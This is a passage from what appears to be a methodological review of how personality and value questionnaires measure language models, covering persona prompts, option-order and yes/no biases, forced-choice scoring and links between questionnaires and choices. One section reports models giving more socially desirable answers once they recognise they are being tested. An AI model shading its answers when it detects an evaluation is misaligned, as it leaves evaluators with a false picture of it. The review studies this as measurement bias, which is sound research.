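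| Flan-PaLM 8B | .69 | .46 | .23 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | .59 | .44 | .15 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | .28 | .20 | .09 |

The first seven models passed. (The paper's summary table gives differences of only .39 for Llama 2-Chat 70B and .38 for GPT-4o mini, but these look like their different-trait figures in the wrong column.) The other six failed completely, with same-trait correlations of .05 or lower. They were base models, which developers had not trained to follow instructions.

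GPT-3.5 Turbo's results show why agreement between inventories isn't enough. Its same-trait correlation is higher than those of three models that pass, but its scores for different traits correlate at .55.

Different traits also correlate substantially with each other in the models that pass, at .38 to .46. In the online sample that Schimmack analysed, the Big Five correlated at only .17 on average, even though they were measured with a single questionnaire, where shared method variance should raise the correlation. The comparison is rough because the questionnaires differ, but the personas seem to vary along fewer independent dimensions than people do. If the traits were really independent and one shared factor affected them all equally, the trait itself would account for about half (.48 / .90) of GPT-4o's agreement between inventories.

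One part of the study concerns values directly. For Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at .74 with achievement and at .73 with conformity on Schwartz's revised questionnaire. Two scores that correlate this strongly with a third can't be unrelated to each other. Their own correlation must be at least

.74 × .73 − √[(1 − .74²)(1 − .73²)] = +.08,

and it would be .54 if conscientiousness were all they had in common. Schwartz places achievement and conformity three steps apart on the circle and would expect a weak or negative correlation. But people's scores also tend to correlate positively before centring, so this doesn't show that the personas are unusual.

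The two inventories are a weak pair of methods because they are so similar. Both ask for ratings on a five-point scale, and each profile used the same description and an equivalent answer scale for both. If one way of wording the scale led a model to give higher ratings, the increase would appear in both inventories and count as agreement between them.

Serapio-García and colleagues recognised this danger and added a test with free text. They had four models write social media posts as 2,250 personas, and software rated the personality expressed in the posts. These ratings correlated with questionnaire scores at .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people. But the prompts described the personas with adjectives such as "extremely talkative" or "a bit silent". A model that follows the adjectives will produce matching posts and questionnaire answers, so much of the .67 correlation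 may come from the shared instruction.

### Five hundred sessions with a random first answer

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, created variation without personas. They used the Technology Acceptance Model, a theory of why people take up a technology, and a 13-item questionnaire about product recommendations on Amazon. The questionnaire measures how useful and easy to use people find the recommendations, and whether they intend to keep buying from Amazon. These are attitudes to a shop rather than values, so the results are only indirect evidence about value tests.

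Changing the sampling randomness had made little difference to the models' answers, so Li and colleagues started each session with a random question and a random answer to it. The model then answered the other 12 questions in random order, with its earlier answers in its context. The researchers ran 500 sessions for each of four models, all now old, and also surveyed 248 people.

Every model passed the Fornell-Larcker rule, because the square roots of average variance extracted (AVE) were all higher than the correlations between constructs:

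| Respondents | Square roots of AVE | Highest correlation between constructs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .83 to .90 | .42 |
| GPT-4o | .88 to .93 | .62 |
| LLaMA-2 | .60 to .72 | .50 |
| LLaMA-3 | .79 to .85 | .67 |
| People | .82 to .90 | .75 |

By this rule, GPT-3.5 separates the constructs much better than people do. But noise can also lower correlations. LLaMA-2's purchase intention scale had an alpha of only .41 and correlated .40 with usefulness. Correcting for unreliability raises that correlation to about .71.

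The constructs also correlate differently in the models than in people. In people, purchase intention correlated at .75 with ease of use and .53 with usefulness. In GPT-4o, the correlations were .54 and .62. (The labels in the published correlation tables seem to have shifted, so these pairs follow the order that fits the paper's other figures.) When Li and colleagues predicted purchase intention from both, usefulness had the larger weight in all four models, while ease of use had the larger weight in people. They still counted the models as matching people because all the weights were positive.

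It is also unclear what the sessions are a sample of. Suppose a model has no opinion about Amazon at all and only tries to be consistent with the first answer. It repeats that answer on questions about the same construct, and carries over a fraction *c* of its distance from the midpoint to questions about the other two. If the first question is equally likely to concern any of the three constructs, any two of them will correlate at

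*r* = (2*c* + *c*²) / (1 + 2*c*²).

With *c* = .3, this gives .58, in the middle of GPT-4o's range of .53 to .62. Items for the same construct would agree perfectly, so the model would easily pass the Fornell-Larcker rule. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o answered in this way, but a model can pass just by giving similar answers to questions that resemble each other. The questions here do resemble each other. For example, three of the four ease-of-use items begin with "It is easy to understand" or "It is easy to learn how to use".

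### Recovering the Schwartz circle from personas

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) studied values directly by giving six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, Schwartz's revised questionnaire. It has 57 portraits and divides the circle into 19 narrower values. In each session, a model answered all the portraits. The researchers ran 300 sessions for every combination of five prompts and two levels of randomness.

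The basic prompt contained only the instructions. With the others, the model had to answer as someone with a particular title and surname, as someone of a given age, gender, job and hobby, as a persona it had written itself, or, in the value anchor prompt, as a person who emphasises one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws".

Rozen and colleagues used multidimensional scaling to map the correlations between values, then measured the distance between this map and one based on 53,472 people. A distance of 0 would mean that the two maps match exactly.

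| Prompt | Distance from the human map |
|---|---|
| Basic | .42 to .92 |
| Age, gender, job and hobby | .15 to .75 |
| Title and surname | .12 to .71 |
| Persona written by the model | .22 to .58 |
| Value anchor | .10 to .23 |

The value anchor gave a good match for every model, while the basic prompt always gave a poor one. The poor match is hard to interpret because sessions with the basic prompt differ only by random sampling, and Rozen and colleagues found very little variation between them. Correlations between scores that barely vary are mostly noise, so they can't show whether a model's default values are distinct.

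The anchored prompts work because of how a model fills in the values that the prompt leaves out. The anchored value gets the highest score, its neighbours on the circle score nearly as high, and scores fall with distance. In five of the six models, this pattern followed a smooth wave. In idealised form,

score = average + *A* × cos(angle between the value and the anchor),

where *A* is the height of the wave. If the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between any two values across personas is simply the cosine of the angle between them. With ten values, neighbours are 36° apart and correlate at +.81, while opposites correlate at −1. Both of Schwartz's axes appear.

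They appear partly because the researchers chose anchors from all around the circle. If the same model had played only two personas, one anchored to benevolence and one to power, every correlation between values would be +1 or −1. Only one axis would remain, even though what the model had learned about values would be the same.

A positivity factor alone can't explain the good matches, because it would put self-direction and security close together. But the map shows only relative closeness, so a bias towards high numbers that raised all the correlations equally could leave it looking much the same. The signs of the correlations therefore matter too.

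Some prompts that mention no values also worked well. Given only titles and surnames, Gemma 2 9B came within .12 of the human map in one setting, nearly as close as with value anchors (.11). Given demographic details, Gemma 2 27B came within .15, slightly closer than with anchors (.17). These results are better evidence than the anchor results that a model has learned how values go together, because the researchers didn't specify the values. Not every model did this well, and Gemini 1.0 Pro was off by as much as .71 with surnames. The models may also be relying on stereotypes about the ethnic groups that the surnames represented.

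*Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) repeated the exercise with seven models, including newer ones such as Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each prompt defined one of the ten values, and the model answered a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. All seven models produced a circular map. On an index where 100 is a perfect match with the human map, they scored between 71 and 88, and larger models did no better than smaller ones.

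They also checked the signs of the correlations by asking the value-prompted models whether they agreed with statements about politics, ethics and personality. In Qwen3-235B, the openness persona's answers correlated negatively with the conservation persona's, and the self-enhancement persona's answers correlated negatively with the self-transcendence persona's. Qwen3 therefore passes the check on both axes, but only when it is prompted to play a persona with a given value.

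### Why the default answers drop out

The limits of this evidence follow from how a correlation works. Write a persona's score on a value as

score = the model's default score for that value + the change that the persona causes.

A model's default scores are the same for every persona, and adding a constant to a set of scores doesn't change their correlation with anything, so the correlations depend only on how the personas change the scores. If one model rates every value 4 by default, another rates benevolence 5 and power 2, and their personas move the scores by the same amounts, the two models produce identical correlation matrices. Default scores can affect the correlations when personas push answers against the end of the scale, but this is a distortion, not a useful measure of the default.

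A model that separates benevolence from power across personas may still answer every value question out of the same habit when it speaks as itself. Meyer and colleagues found such habits in models' default answers, at least on personality and risk questionnaires. Their finding doesn't conflict with the good results from personas, because the two designs measure different things.

The researcher can even fix the correlations between traits in advance. In another experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues told models to be extremely high or extremely low on each of the five traits at once, using all 32 possible combinations equally often. The traits in the prompts were therefore uncorrelated. A model that followed every instruction would show five uncorrelated traits, however it would have answered without a persona.

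A model can still fail this test. When only agreeableness was in the prompt, Flan-PaLM 8B's median agreeableness score rose from 2.37 at the lowest level to 4.12 at the highest. With all five traits in the prompt, it ranged only from 2.88 to 3.52. Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o still shifted each trait by at least 2.5 points on average. They can follow all five instructions without confusing them, which takes some knowledge of what the traits mean.

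The mix of personas also affects how well a model matches the human map. Yehudai and colleagues weighted the same kinds of persona in five ways, for example equally or by how common each dominant value is among people. GPT-OSS-120B's match ranged from 72 to 80 depending on the weights. The mix that matched best on average included unprompted answers to represent the 53% of people who have no dominant value.

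### A 2026 test with less similar methods

A stronger design would compare methods that differ more than two rating questionnaires do. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, used ratings, choices between actions in 30 scenarios, and free-text answers that another model scored. They measured six narrow personality traits, such as assertiveness and respectfulness, in four models released in 2025 or 2026. The personas were 75 fictional characters and public figures, plus 200 they built from people's conversations with chatbots.

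Ratings and scenario choices for the same trait correlated at .69 to .80 on average, depending on the set of personas, and ratings and free text correlated at .59 to .71. These correlations are high for such different methods. But when Zhang and colleagues applied Campbell and Fiske's criteria, correlations for the same trait were higher than correlations between different traits in only 68%, 75% and 63% of the tests for the three sets of personas.

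Zhang and colleagues argue that a response style that shifted scores on all six traits together would not produce this separation. But a style added to real differences between personas can raise all the correlations without changing their order. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't tell from their tests how much of the agreement comes from the persona and how much from the model's general style.

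Users of a website had voted on the personalities of the 75 well-known personas, which provided an outside check. On average, these votes correlated at .62 with the models' self-ratings, .57 with their scenario choices and .52 with their free text. The models' portrayals therefore partly match how people see these characters, although some of the votes may have been in the training data.

The results also show how much the agreement depends on what the prompt supplies. For the same 75 personas, Zhang and colleagues correlated each persona's self-ratings with its behaviour across the six traits:

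| What the prompt contained | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The name and a statement of the traits | .92 |
| The name alone | .85 |
| Encyclopedia text without the name | .81 |
| A description drawn from dialogue | .81 |
| The dialogue itself | .74 |

Agreement is highest when the prompt states the traits outright. The .74 agreement for raw dialogue is more informative because the model had to infer the personality and then apply it in two formats.

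### When control over the persona is the goal

For many uses, a persona study tests the right thing, and the model's default answers don't matter. A company that tests a customer service chatbot on simulated customers needs the impatient ones to behave impatiently, and a researcher who simulates a survey needs respondents who differ in the right ways. Yehudai and colleagues propose value prompts for this purpose. They found that the relations between values and behaviour in their simulated populations resembled those in human studies, with an average correlation of .59 between the two patterns.

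The personas must also differ only in the requested way, and the evidence on this is less encouraging. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) had models invent people to fit a set of answers to a personality questionnaire. In one condition they changed only the answers that count towards psychoticism, a trait that involves being tough-minded and unconventional. The share of GPT-4o's invented people who were politically progressive rose from 35% to 98%, and the share who were LGBTQ+ rose from 30% to 94%. Personas meant to differ only in psychoticism would therefore also differ in their politics, and probably in their values.

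Simulated survey respondents are also too uniform. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a follow-up to *Plausible but Not Valid*, reports that questionnaire items correlate at .36 on average for the typical language model, compared with .22 for 263 people. The first component accounts for 49% of the variance, compared with 28% in people. Fourteen other systems, which the paper calls decision models, came closer to the human level, at .28. But 13 of them separated the subscales less well than people do, so a realistic average correlation doesn't guarantee distinct scores.

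*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) traces a similar problem to the persona descriptions themselves. It matches 14,000 synthetic respondents with real participants in the European Social Survey. Each persona uses the matched participant's characteristics, and the participant's answers to 15 attitude questions serve as the benchmark. These characteristics determined the synthetic answers far more strongly than they determined the real ones. Removing the three most influential characteristics eliminated about half of the variation that the personas explained. If a model answers value questions in the same way, scores for different values will rise and fall together because they depend on the same few characteristics, and adding detail to the persona may not help.

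## Experiments that change wording, response format and scoring

To find out how much of a score comes from the test, researchers keep the model and persona the same and change one feature of the test, such as the order of the options. If a change that shouldn't matter moves the scores for benevolence, security and power together, those scores share an influence other than values.

### The order and labels of the options

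Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from a US census survey. They shuffled the answer options to each question but kept the labels A, B, C in sequence. If there are two options, a model that responds to their content should then choose A half the time. All the models deviated substantially from this, often by favouring A. Averaged over the different orders, the answers of models without further tuning were close to uniform. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that models seemed to share the opinions of certain groups because near-uniform answers look most like those of whichever group is most evenly divided.

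Census questions ask about facts such as health insurance. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested value and opinion items as well, using four families of open models. They changed the prompt in seven ways and measured consistency, which is the share of versions that produced the model's most common answer. Five of the changes were:

| Change to the prompt | Value and opinion items | Factual items |
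|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | .33 | .49 |
| Layout | .74 | .87 |
| Labels of the options | .77 | .83 |
| Paraphrase | .89 | .94 |
| Near-synonyms | .93 | .94 |

When four options rotate through four positions, a model that always picks A scores .25, so a score of .33 is close to what a model would get by ignoring the content. But the figure for factual items is oddly low, because a model that knows an answer should choose it in any position. Matching shuffled answers by letter instead of by content would produce a figure this low, so both figures for option order need to be confirmed.

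Chetvergov and colleagues found smaller effects when they showed pairs of responses in both orders. Position affected the choices in all 18 model configurations that had enough data. Configurations chose A between 39% and 66% of the time, with a median of 52%.

Rating scales can also run in either direction. In an example from *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) about how important religion is in the respondent's life, 1 can mean either "very important" or "not at all important". *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that a small model, Phi-3-mini, tended to choose the later options on the scale whichever population group it was imitating. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) also found that changing the labels or order of the options affected measured values more than other changes to the template did.

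If a value questionnaire always presents its scale in the same direction, a model's preference for later options will raise or lower all of its value scores together. Using both directions equally often and averaging the answers removes this effect, but the census study shows that little signal may remain in the answers afterwards.

### Agreeing with a question and its opposite

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models about legal texts in several wordings. In one wording, Braun asked whether the model agreed with a statement, such as that a clause is valid, and in another, whether it disagreed. Braun concluded that in English the models lean toward answering "no", whether that means agreement or disagreement.

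The published counts for this pair of wordings support the opposite conclusion. A consistent respondent would say "no" to exactly one of the two questions about each text, giving 3,394 "no" answers for the 3,394 English items. Four of the five models gave only 2,374 to 2,712, and GPT-4o gave 3,453. Llama 3.1 8B must have said "yes" to both questions for at least 889 items. So four of the models seem to have an ordinary tendency to agree. Braun instead compared the number of "no" answers with how often the model chose the second option in a neutral wording, even for the disagree question, where "no" corresponds to the first option. The questions are about legal language and each wording had only one prompt, so the results are only indirect evidence about values.

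A yes/no question also combines three things a model might favour: the word "yes", the option listed first, and the act of affirming. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated their effects in ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. The models gave 1.35 million answers about 20 moral dilemmas in which one course of action breaks a moral rule for the greater good.

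Huang asked either whether the model approved of that course or whether it opposed it, and printed either "yes" or "no" first. Let *d* be how often the model supports the course when the question is about approving, minus how often it supports the course when the question is about opposing. A consistent respondent has a *d* of zero. Otherwise,

- *d* with "yes" first = word effect + position effect
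- *d* with "no" first = word effect − position effect.

Half the sum of *d* with "yes" first and *d* with "no" first gives the word effect, and half their difference gives the position effect. With "yes" first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning said "no" nearly every time, whether the question was about approving or opposing, and its *d* was −.91. The word effect was −.70 and the position effect −.21, so *d* would be −.49 with "no" first.

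The word effect still mixes a preference for the word "yes" with a preference for affirming. Huang therefore repeated the experiment with the labels A and B, either of which could stand for the affirmative answer. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had seemed almost unbiased in the yes/no format, with a *d* of −.08. With neutral labels, it favoured the affirmative answer by +.42, where the maximum is 1. One possible explanation is that a preference for affirming and an aversion to the word "yes" cancelled out in the yes/no format.

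Every combination of model and reasoning setting had at least one such bias. Reasoning reduced some of them. Luna's preference for affirming, for example, fell from .42 to .22. The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model had no strong preference and almost disappeared where it had one. A test made up of questions on which a model has strong preferences would therefore understate its biases.

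Averaging the approve and oppose answers cancels these effects. Across dilemmas, the averaged answers typically correlated at .87 with the decisions in the models' free-text responses. This is good evidence that the formats converge, but all the dilemmas lie on one axis, from following rules to weighing consequences, so they can't show whether a test separates different values.

### Better scores when the model can recognise the test

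Even a model that reads every question carefully may choose answers that make a good impression. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, tested this with a 100-item Big Five questionnaire. They varied how many items appeared in one prompt, from 1 to 20, and started a new conversation each time. A single item gives little away, while twenty make a personality test easy to recognise. GPT-4's scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

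| Trait | One item per prompt | Twenty items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Scores on all five traits moved in the desirable direction. After seeing five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could tell more than 90% of the time that the items came from a personality survey. Even when the prompt contained only one item, telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect as showing it five.

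Agreement bias can't explain the whole shift toward desirable scores. When Salecha and colleagues reversed the wording of every item, scores still shifted in that direction by 0.54 human standard deviations, compared with 1.15 when all items were forward-keyed. The average of the two, about 0.85, is the part of the shift that doesn't depend on keying.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 treats an isolated statement about its character as not applying to it and picks a neutral answer, but answers more definitely when the prompt looks like a questionnaire. Its scores for single items are all fairly close to 3, the midpoint of the scale. If this explanation is right, the twenty-item scores aren't necessarily a distortion of more honest ones, because definite answers from a model trained to be helpful and calm would also be desirable ones.

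*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) considers similar alternatives. Four OpenAI models answered four health questionnaires as a random member of the public, either one item at a time or all at once. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the scores were healthier when all the items appeared together. GPT-4o mini's anxiety score, for example, fell from 15.8 to 7.7 out of 21. The higher score would indicate severe anxiety in a patient, so the one-item format hardly portrays an ordinary person believably. Some answers were near the midpoint of the scale, but those on an alcohol questionnaire were not, and there GPT-4o mini's answers indicated more drinking when all the items appeared together. O'Malley therefore does not settle on a mechanism. Both studies used models that are now old.

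Fedorinina and colleagues put whole questionnaires into one prompt and found more desirable profiles than Meyer and colleagues, who presented each item alone. This difference may also be partly due to models recognizing the test.

Such a shift affects correlations across models only if its size varies, and it does. Across eight models, the shift from one item to ten ranged from 0.18 human standard deviations in Llama 2 to 1.06 in GPT-4, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Suppose that models' trait scores otherwise vary independently, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If each model's shift affects all its traits equally, any two traits, with neuroticism reversed, will correlate at

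0.32² / (0.5² + 0.32²) = .29.

A moderate shared factor can therefore arise just because some models respond more strongly than others to being tested. The same could easily happen with values, since most value items also sound good, but neither study tested values.

### Fake-good instructions and matched pairs

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested whether a different response format makes it harder for language models to give a good impression. They started with 98 statements from a Big Five inventory. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated from 1 to 9 how desirable each statement would be in an adult. On a separate list of 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at .95 with human ratings.

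Software then selected 30 pairs of statements that describe different traits but are almost equally desirable. For example:

- "Respect others" (9.00) and "Remain calm under pressure" (9.00).
- "Am easy to satisfy" (6.63) and "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" (6.65).
- "Get back at others" (1.03) and "Shirk my duties" (1.03).

The largest difference within a pair was 0.18. A respondent who wants to look good gains nothing by choosing one statement over the other.

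Nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, took the test as the same 50 personas. The prompts described each persona's standing on all five traits. Each persona rated the 60 statements individually on a seven-point scale, and also judged the 30 pairs on a seven-point scale from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate". It did both once with instructions to answer as honestly as possible and once with instructions to give a really good impression.

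For each model and trait, Okada and colleagues measured the effect of the instruction as

*d* = average change across the 50 personas / standard deviation of the changes.

Nine models and five traits give 45 such shifts. With ratings, all 45 were statistically significant and in the desirable direction, but only 4 were significant with matched pairs. The effects with ratings were about as large as those found in people who receive similar instructions.

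The other 41 shifts may not have been zero, because with 50 personas and a correction for multiple comparisons, a shift has to reach a *d* of roughly .5 to count as significant. Okada and colleagues also point out that some models still shifted noticeably in the paired format. Even so, the contrast between the formats is too consistent for the significance threshold to explain it.

Despite the improvement, scores from pairs usually recovered the personas' traits less well than scores from ratings. Okada and colleagues could check this because the prompts specified each persona's traits. With pairs, most models' scores still correlated at .50 or more with the intended traits. Part of the loss may come from the amount of data, since each persona gave 60 ratings but only 30 judgments of pairs.

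This experiment tested personality and faking on instruction, not the values that a model reports by default. A model that can make a persona look good when told to doesn't necessarily shade its own answers to the same degree. To measure a model's default values, the pairs would also have to be matched using different desirability ratings, because obedience or a desire for influence may seem more or less desirable in an AI system than in a human adult.

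Forced choice may help with more than social desirability bias. In *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that a forced-choice test captured differences between models better than ratings did and was less affected by sampling randomness.

### Why forced-choice scores correlate negatively

The obvious way to score a forced-choice test is to count how often a respondent chooses each value. But these counts are ipsative. Suppose that a test compares benevolence, security and power in pairs and gives one point to the winner each time. There are three comparisons, so every respondent has three points in total. A respondent with consistent priorities gets 2, 1 and 0 points in some order:

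| Respondent | Benevolence | Security | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

These six respondents cover every possible ranking once, so there is no pattern to their priorities. Yet every pair of scores correlates at −.5.

The general formula follows from the constant total. Let *k* scores each have a variance of *v*, and let *r* be the average correlation between them. The variance of their sum is

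*kv* + *k*(*k* − 1)*rv*.

A constant has no variance, so this must equal zero. Solving for *r* gives −1/(*k* − 1), which is −.5 for three values and −.11 for ten, whatever the respondents are like.

Ipsative scores also make a multitrait-multimethod matrix look better than it should. If both methods give ipsative scores for ten values, with equal variances, each value's correlations with the ten scores from the other method must add up to zero. For example, if questionnaire benevolence correlates at only .10 with forced-choice benevolence, its correlations with the other nine forced-choice values must average about −.01. Any positive same-value correlation therefore exceeds the average different-value correlation, so a summary based on averages is no longer a real test of discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske's second criterion is still a real test because it compares the same-value correlation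 with each of the others individually.

The same arithmetic affects predictions of behaviour. If benevolence scores correlate positively with helping, scores for some other value have to correlate negatively with helping, even if that value has nothing to do with it.

### How item response models help

Counting choices also discards how strongly each respondent holds the values overall. A respondent who cares a great deal about all three values and one who cares little about any of them get the same counts if they rank the values the same way. *How IRT can solve problems of ipsative data in forced-choice questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2013) addresses this with item response theory, which models how the probability of each answer depends on the respondent's traits and on the item.

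In Okada and colleagues' version, every statement has an appeal for a given respondent:

appeal = *a* × trait.

The trait is the respondent's level of the quality the statement describes, and *a* is how strongly the statement reflects it. For a reverse-keyed statement, *a* is negative. The answer depends on the difference in appeal:

probability of answering *k* or higher = logistic[(appeal of right − appeal of left) / √2 − threshold for *k*].

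The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the thresholds allow for pairs in which one side has an advantage with every respondent. Software estimates the traits that best explain all of a respondent's answers. These estimates don't have to add up to a constant.

An example shows how this can recover the overall level. One respondent has a benevolence of 2 and a security of 1, and another has 1 and 0. If a pair consists of "Helping people matters to me" and "Safety matters to me", both with an *a* of 1, the difference in appeal is 1 for both respondents, so the pair can't distinguish them. If the second statement is instead "Safety does not matter to me", with an *a* of −1, the difference is 2 − (−1) = 3 for the first respondent and 1 − 0 = 1 for the second. Unequal values of *a* also separate the respondents. If *a* is 1.5 for the benevolence statement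 and 0.5 for the original security statement, the differences are 2.5 and 1.5.

Matching for desirability rules out the most informative pairs, such as helping people versus not caring about safety, because almost anyone who wants to look good will choose the first. In all 30 of Okada and colleagues' pairs, both statements describe the desirable end of their traits or both describe the undesirable end (counting low neuroticism as desirable). If a persona improves by the same amount on all five traits, the difference in appeal between the two statements in a pair hardly changes. This makes the format resistant to faking, but it also hides a real difference between a persona who has good qualities on every trait and one who has few.

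We can estimate how much accuracy this loses. Okada and colleagues drew the personas' traits from a distribution in which the five traits correlate at .31 on average, with neuroticism reversed. A persona's overall level then accounts for (1 + 4 × .31) / 5, or about 45%, of the variance in the traits. Scores that missed the overall level but measured everything else perfectly would correlate at about √.55 = .74 with the true traits. Unequal values of *a* can recover some of the overall level, and noise will lower the correlation. So much of the lost accuracy probably comes from the matching itself, and collecting more pairs of the same kind would not restore it.

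In the simulations in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, item response models performed well under ideal conditions, but their estimates were not reliable enough in most conditions.

Losing the overall level matters less for values than for personality, because Schwartz's theory is about priorities among values. It does matter when testing whether value scores share a factor, because matched pairs remove most of a shared factor by design. A low correlation between benevolence and security in this format therefore doesn't show that ratings of the two were distinct.

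### What centring removes and what it creates

Centring, which subtracts each respondent's average rating from their individual ratings, does something similar after the respondent has answered. Suppose a respondent has no priorities and would rate benevolence, security and power at 4 each. The table shows the effect of two biases.

| Bias | Raw scores | Centred scores |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for every value | 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
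| +1 for benevolence, +0.5 for security, −1 for power | 5, 4.5, 3 | +0.83, +0.33, −1.17 |

The uniform bias disappears. The respondent in the second row still appears to care about others and to reject power, but the whole profile comes from how good each value sounds.

Centred scores are ipsative too, and the consequences are more serious than a slight negative tilt. Let ten raw scores have a variance of 1, and let every pair correlate at *r*. After centring,

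- the variance of each score is (1 − *r*) × 9/10
- the covariance of any two scores is −(1 − *r*)/10.

If ten values have equal variances and every pair correlates at the same *r*, every correlation after centring is −1/9, for any *r* below 1. A questionnaire whose values are unrelated therefore produces the same centred correlations as one whose values correlate at .9, so those correlations can't show which questionnaire separated the values.

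Reliability after centring can distinguish the two questionnaires. If noise makes up 8% of the variance of each raw score in both, their raw reliability is .92. Centring leaves 9/10 of that noise variance, or .072. In the questionnaire with unrelated values, each centred score has a variance of .90, so its reliability is still .92. In the other, the variance is only .09, most of it noise, so the reliability falls to .20.

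For models, researchers can estimate this directly by rerunning the questionnaire in a changed format, for example with the scale reversed, and correlating the centred scores from the two runs. Repeating it in the same format isn't enough, because a preference for certain options on certain items would recur.

### Which remedy addresses which cause

Each of these procedures deals with a different source of shared variation:

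| Remedy | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Use every option order and label equally often | Preference for a position or a label | Agreement with any statement, positivity |
| Ask each question and its opposite | Agreement with any statement | Positivity |
| Present each item alone | Much of the shift when a model recognises a test | Neutral answers to items that lack context |
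| Pair statements that sound equally good | Most positivity | Preference for left or right, unless the sides vary |
| Centre each respondent's scores | A shift that is equal for all values | Positivity that differs by value |

Varying the order and wording preserves real differences in overall level, so researchers can do this first and then measure how strongly the values still correlate. If they centre the scores or use matched pairs from the start, they can't tell how large the shared factor was.

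Matched pairs are most useful for checking priorities that could simply reflect a preference for statements that sound good. If a model rates benevolence far above power, and still favors benevolence when choosing between a modest statement about kindness and an equally appealing one about leadership, that preference is a much less likely explanation. Such pairs may be hard to write for power, since statements about wanting to dominate others rarely sound good, and softening them until they do may turn them into statements about achievement.

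## Questionnaires compared with choices and free text

Even when questionnaire items are reworded or matched, the model is still describing itself. A more demanding test compares these self-descriptions with the actions the model picks, or with the replies it is likely to write, scored for the same values. This comparison can provide the cross-method correlations in the matrix. However, the main studies of this kind report a different correlation, which is easy to mistake for the one that belongs in the matrix.

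Suppose model A rates benevolence 6 and power 2, while model B rates them 5 and 1. In a set of scenarios, A picks the action expressing benevolence 20% of the time and the one expressing power 3% of the time, while B picks them 25% and 5% of the time. Each model ranks benevolence above power in both its ratings and its choices, so its two profiles agree. But A rates both values higher than B does and chooses both less often. An entry in the matrix compares respondents on one value at a time, so the entries for benevolence and power would be negative.

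### Three thousand requests for advice

*Knowing But Not Doing* introduced VALACT-15K, a set of 15,000 four-option questions based on 3,000 Reddit posts about careers, money, education, relationships and ethics. For each post, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten possible actions, one per Schwartz value, and the researchers divided these 20 actions into five questions. In one post, a parent is upset that an ex-partner plans to introduce their three-year-old to a new girlfriend. The options include insisting on being consulted in future and reminding the ex-partner of family traditions.

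Ten models from American and Chinese companies, all from 2024 or 2025, answered these scenario questions and Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire. So did 47 Americans, who each saw about 110 of the scenarios. The questionnaire profile correlated with the scenario profile at .32 for the models and .41 for the people. Each profile has only ten values. Treating these as independent data points gives 95% confidence intervals of about −.39 to .79 for the models and −.30 to .83 for the people. The link looks weak in both groups, but the intervals are too wide to conclude that models are less consistent than people.

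The models could usually recognise the values. When the researchers named a value and asked for the action that best reflected it, four models were right 88.7% of the time on average. Accuracy fell by up to 6.6 percentage points when the models had to act as a person who holds that value.

The questionnaire may have encouraged desirable answers, as in Salecha and colleagues' experiment, because it was easy to recognise. All 40 items appeared in one prompt, and at least two of the five prompt versions named Schwartz.

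The scenario scores have their own problem, because they depend on how good the advice is. If the actions written for power tend to be bad advice, almost everyone will avoid them, whatever they think of power, and the resulting profile will partly reflect the quality of the options. This could partly explain why the average profile of the models correlated at .99 with that of the people.

### Near-identical models leave little to correlate

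The scenario profiles of any two models correlated at .99 or 1.00, while correlations between two people's profiles ranged from −.79 to .98. *Knowing But Not Doing* attributes the models' uniformity to alignment training, in which developers train models towards approved behaviour.

Part of the contrast with people comes from the amount of data. A value that a respondent chooses 10% of the time has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points after 110 scenarios, but only 0.24 points after 15,000. Suppose that the true percentages for the ten values have a standard deviation of 3 points. Two people with identical priorities would then have profiles that correlate at only

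3² / (3² + 2.9²) = .52.

Real differences between people probably exist too, since noise of this size would rarely produce a correlation of −.79. Scoring each model on a separate random set of 110 scenarios would make the comparison fairer.

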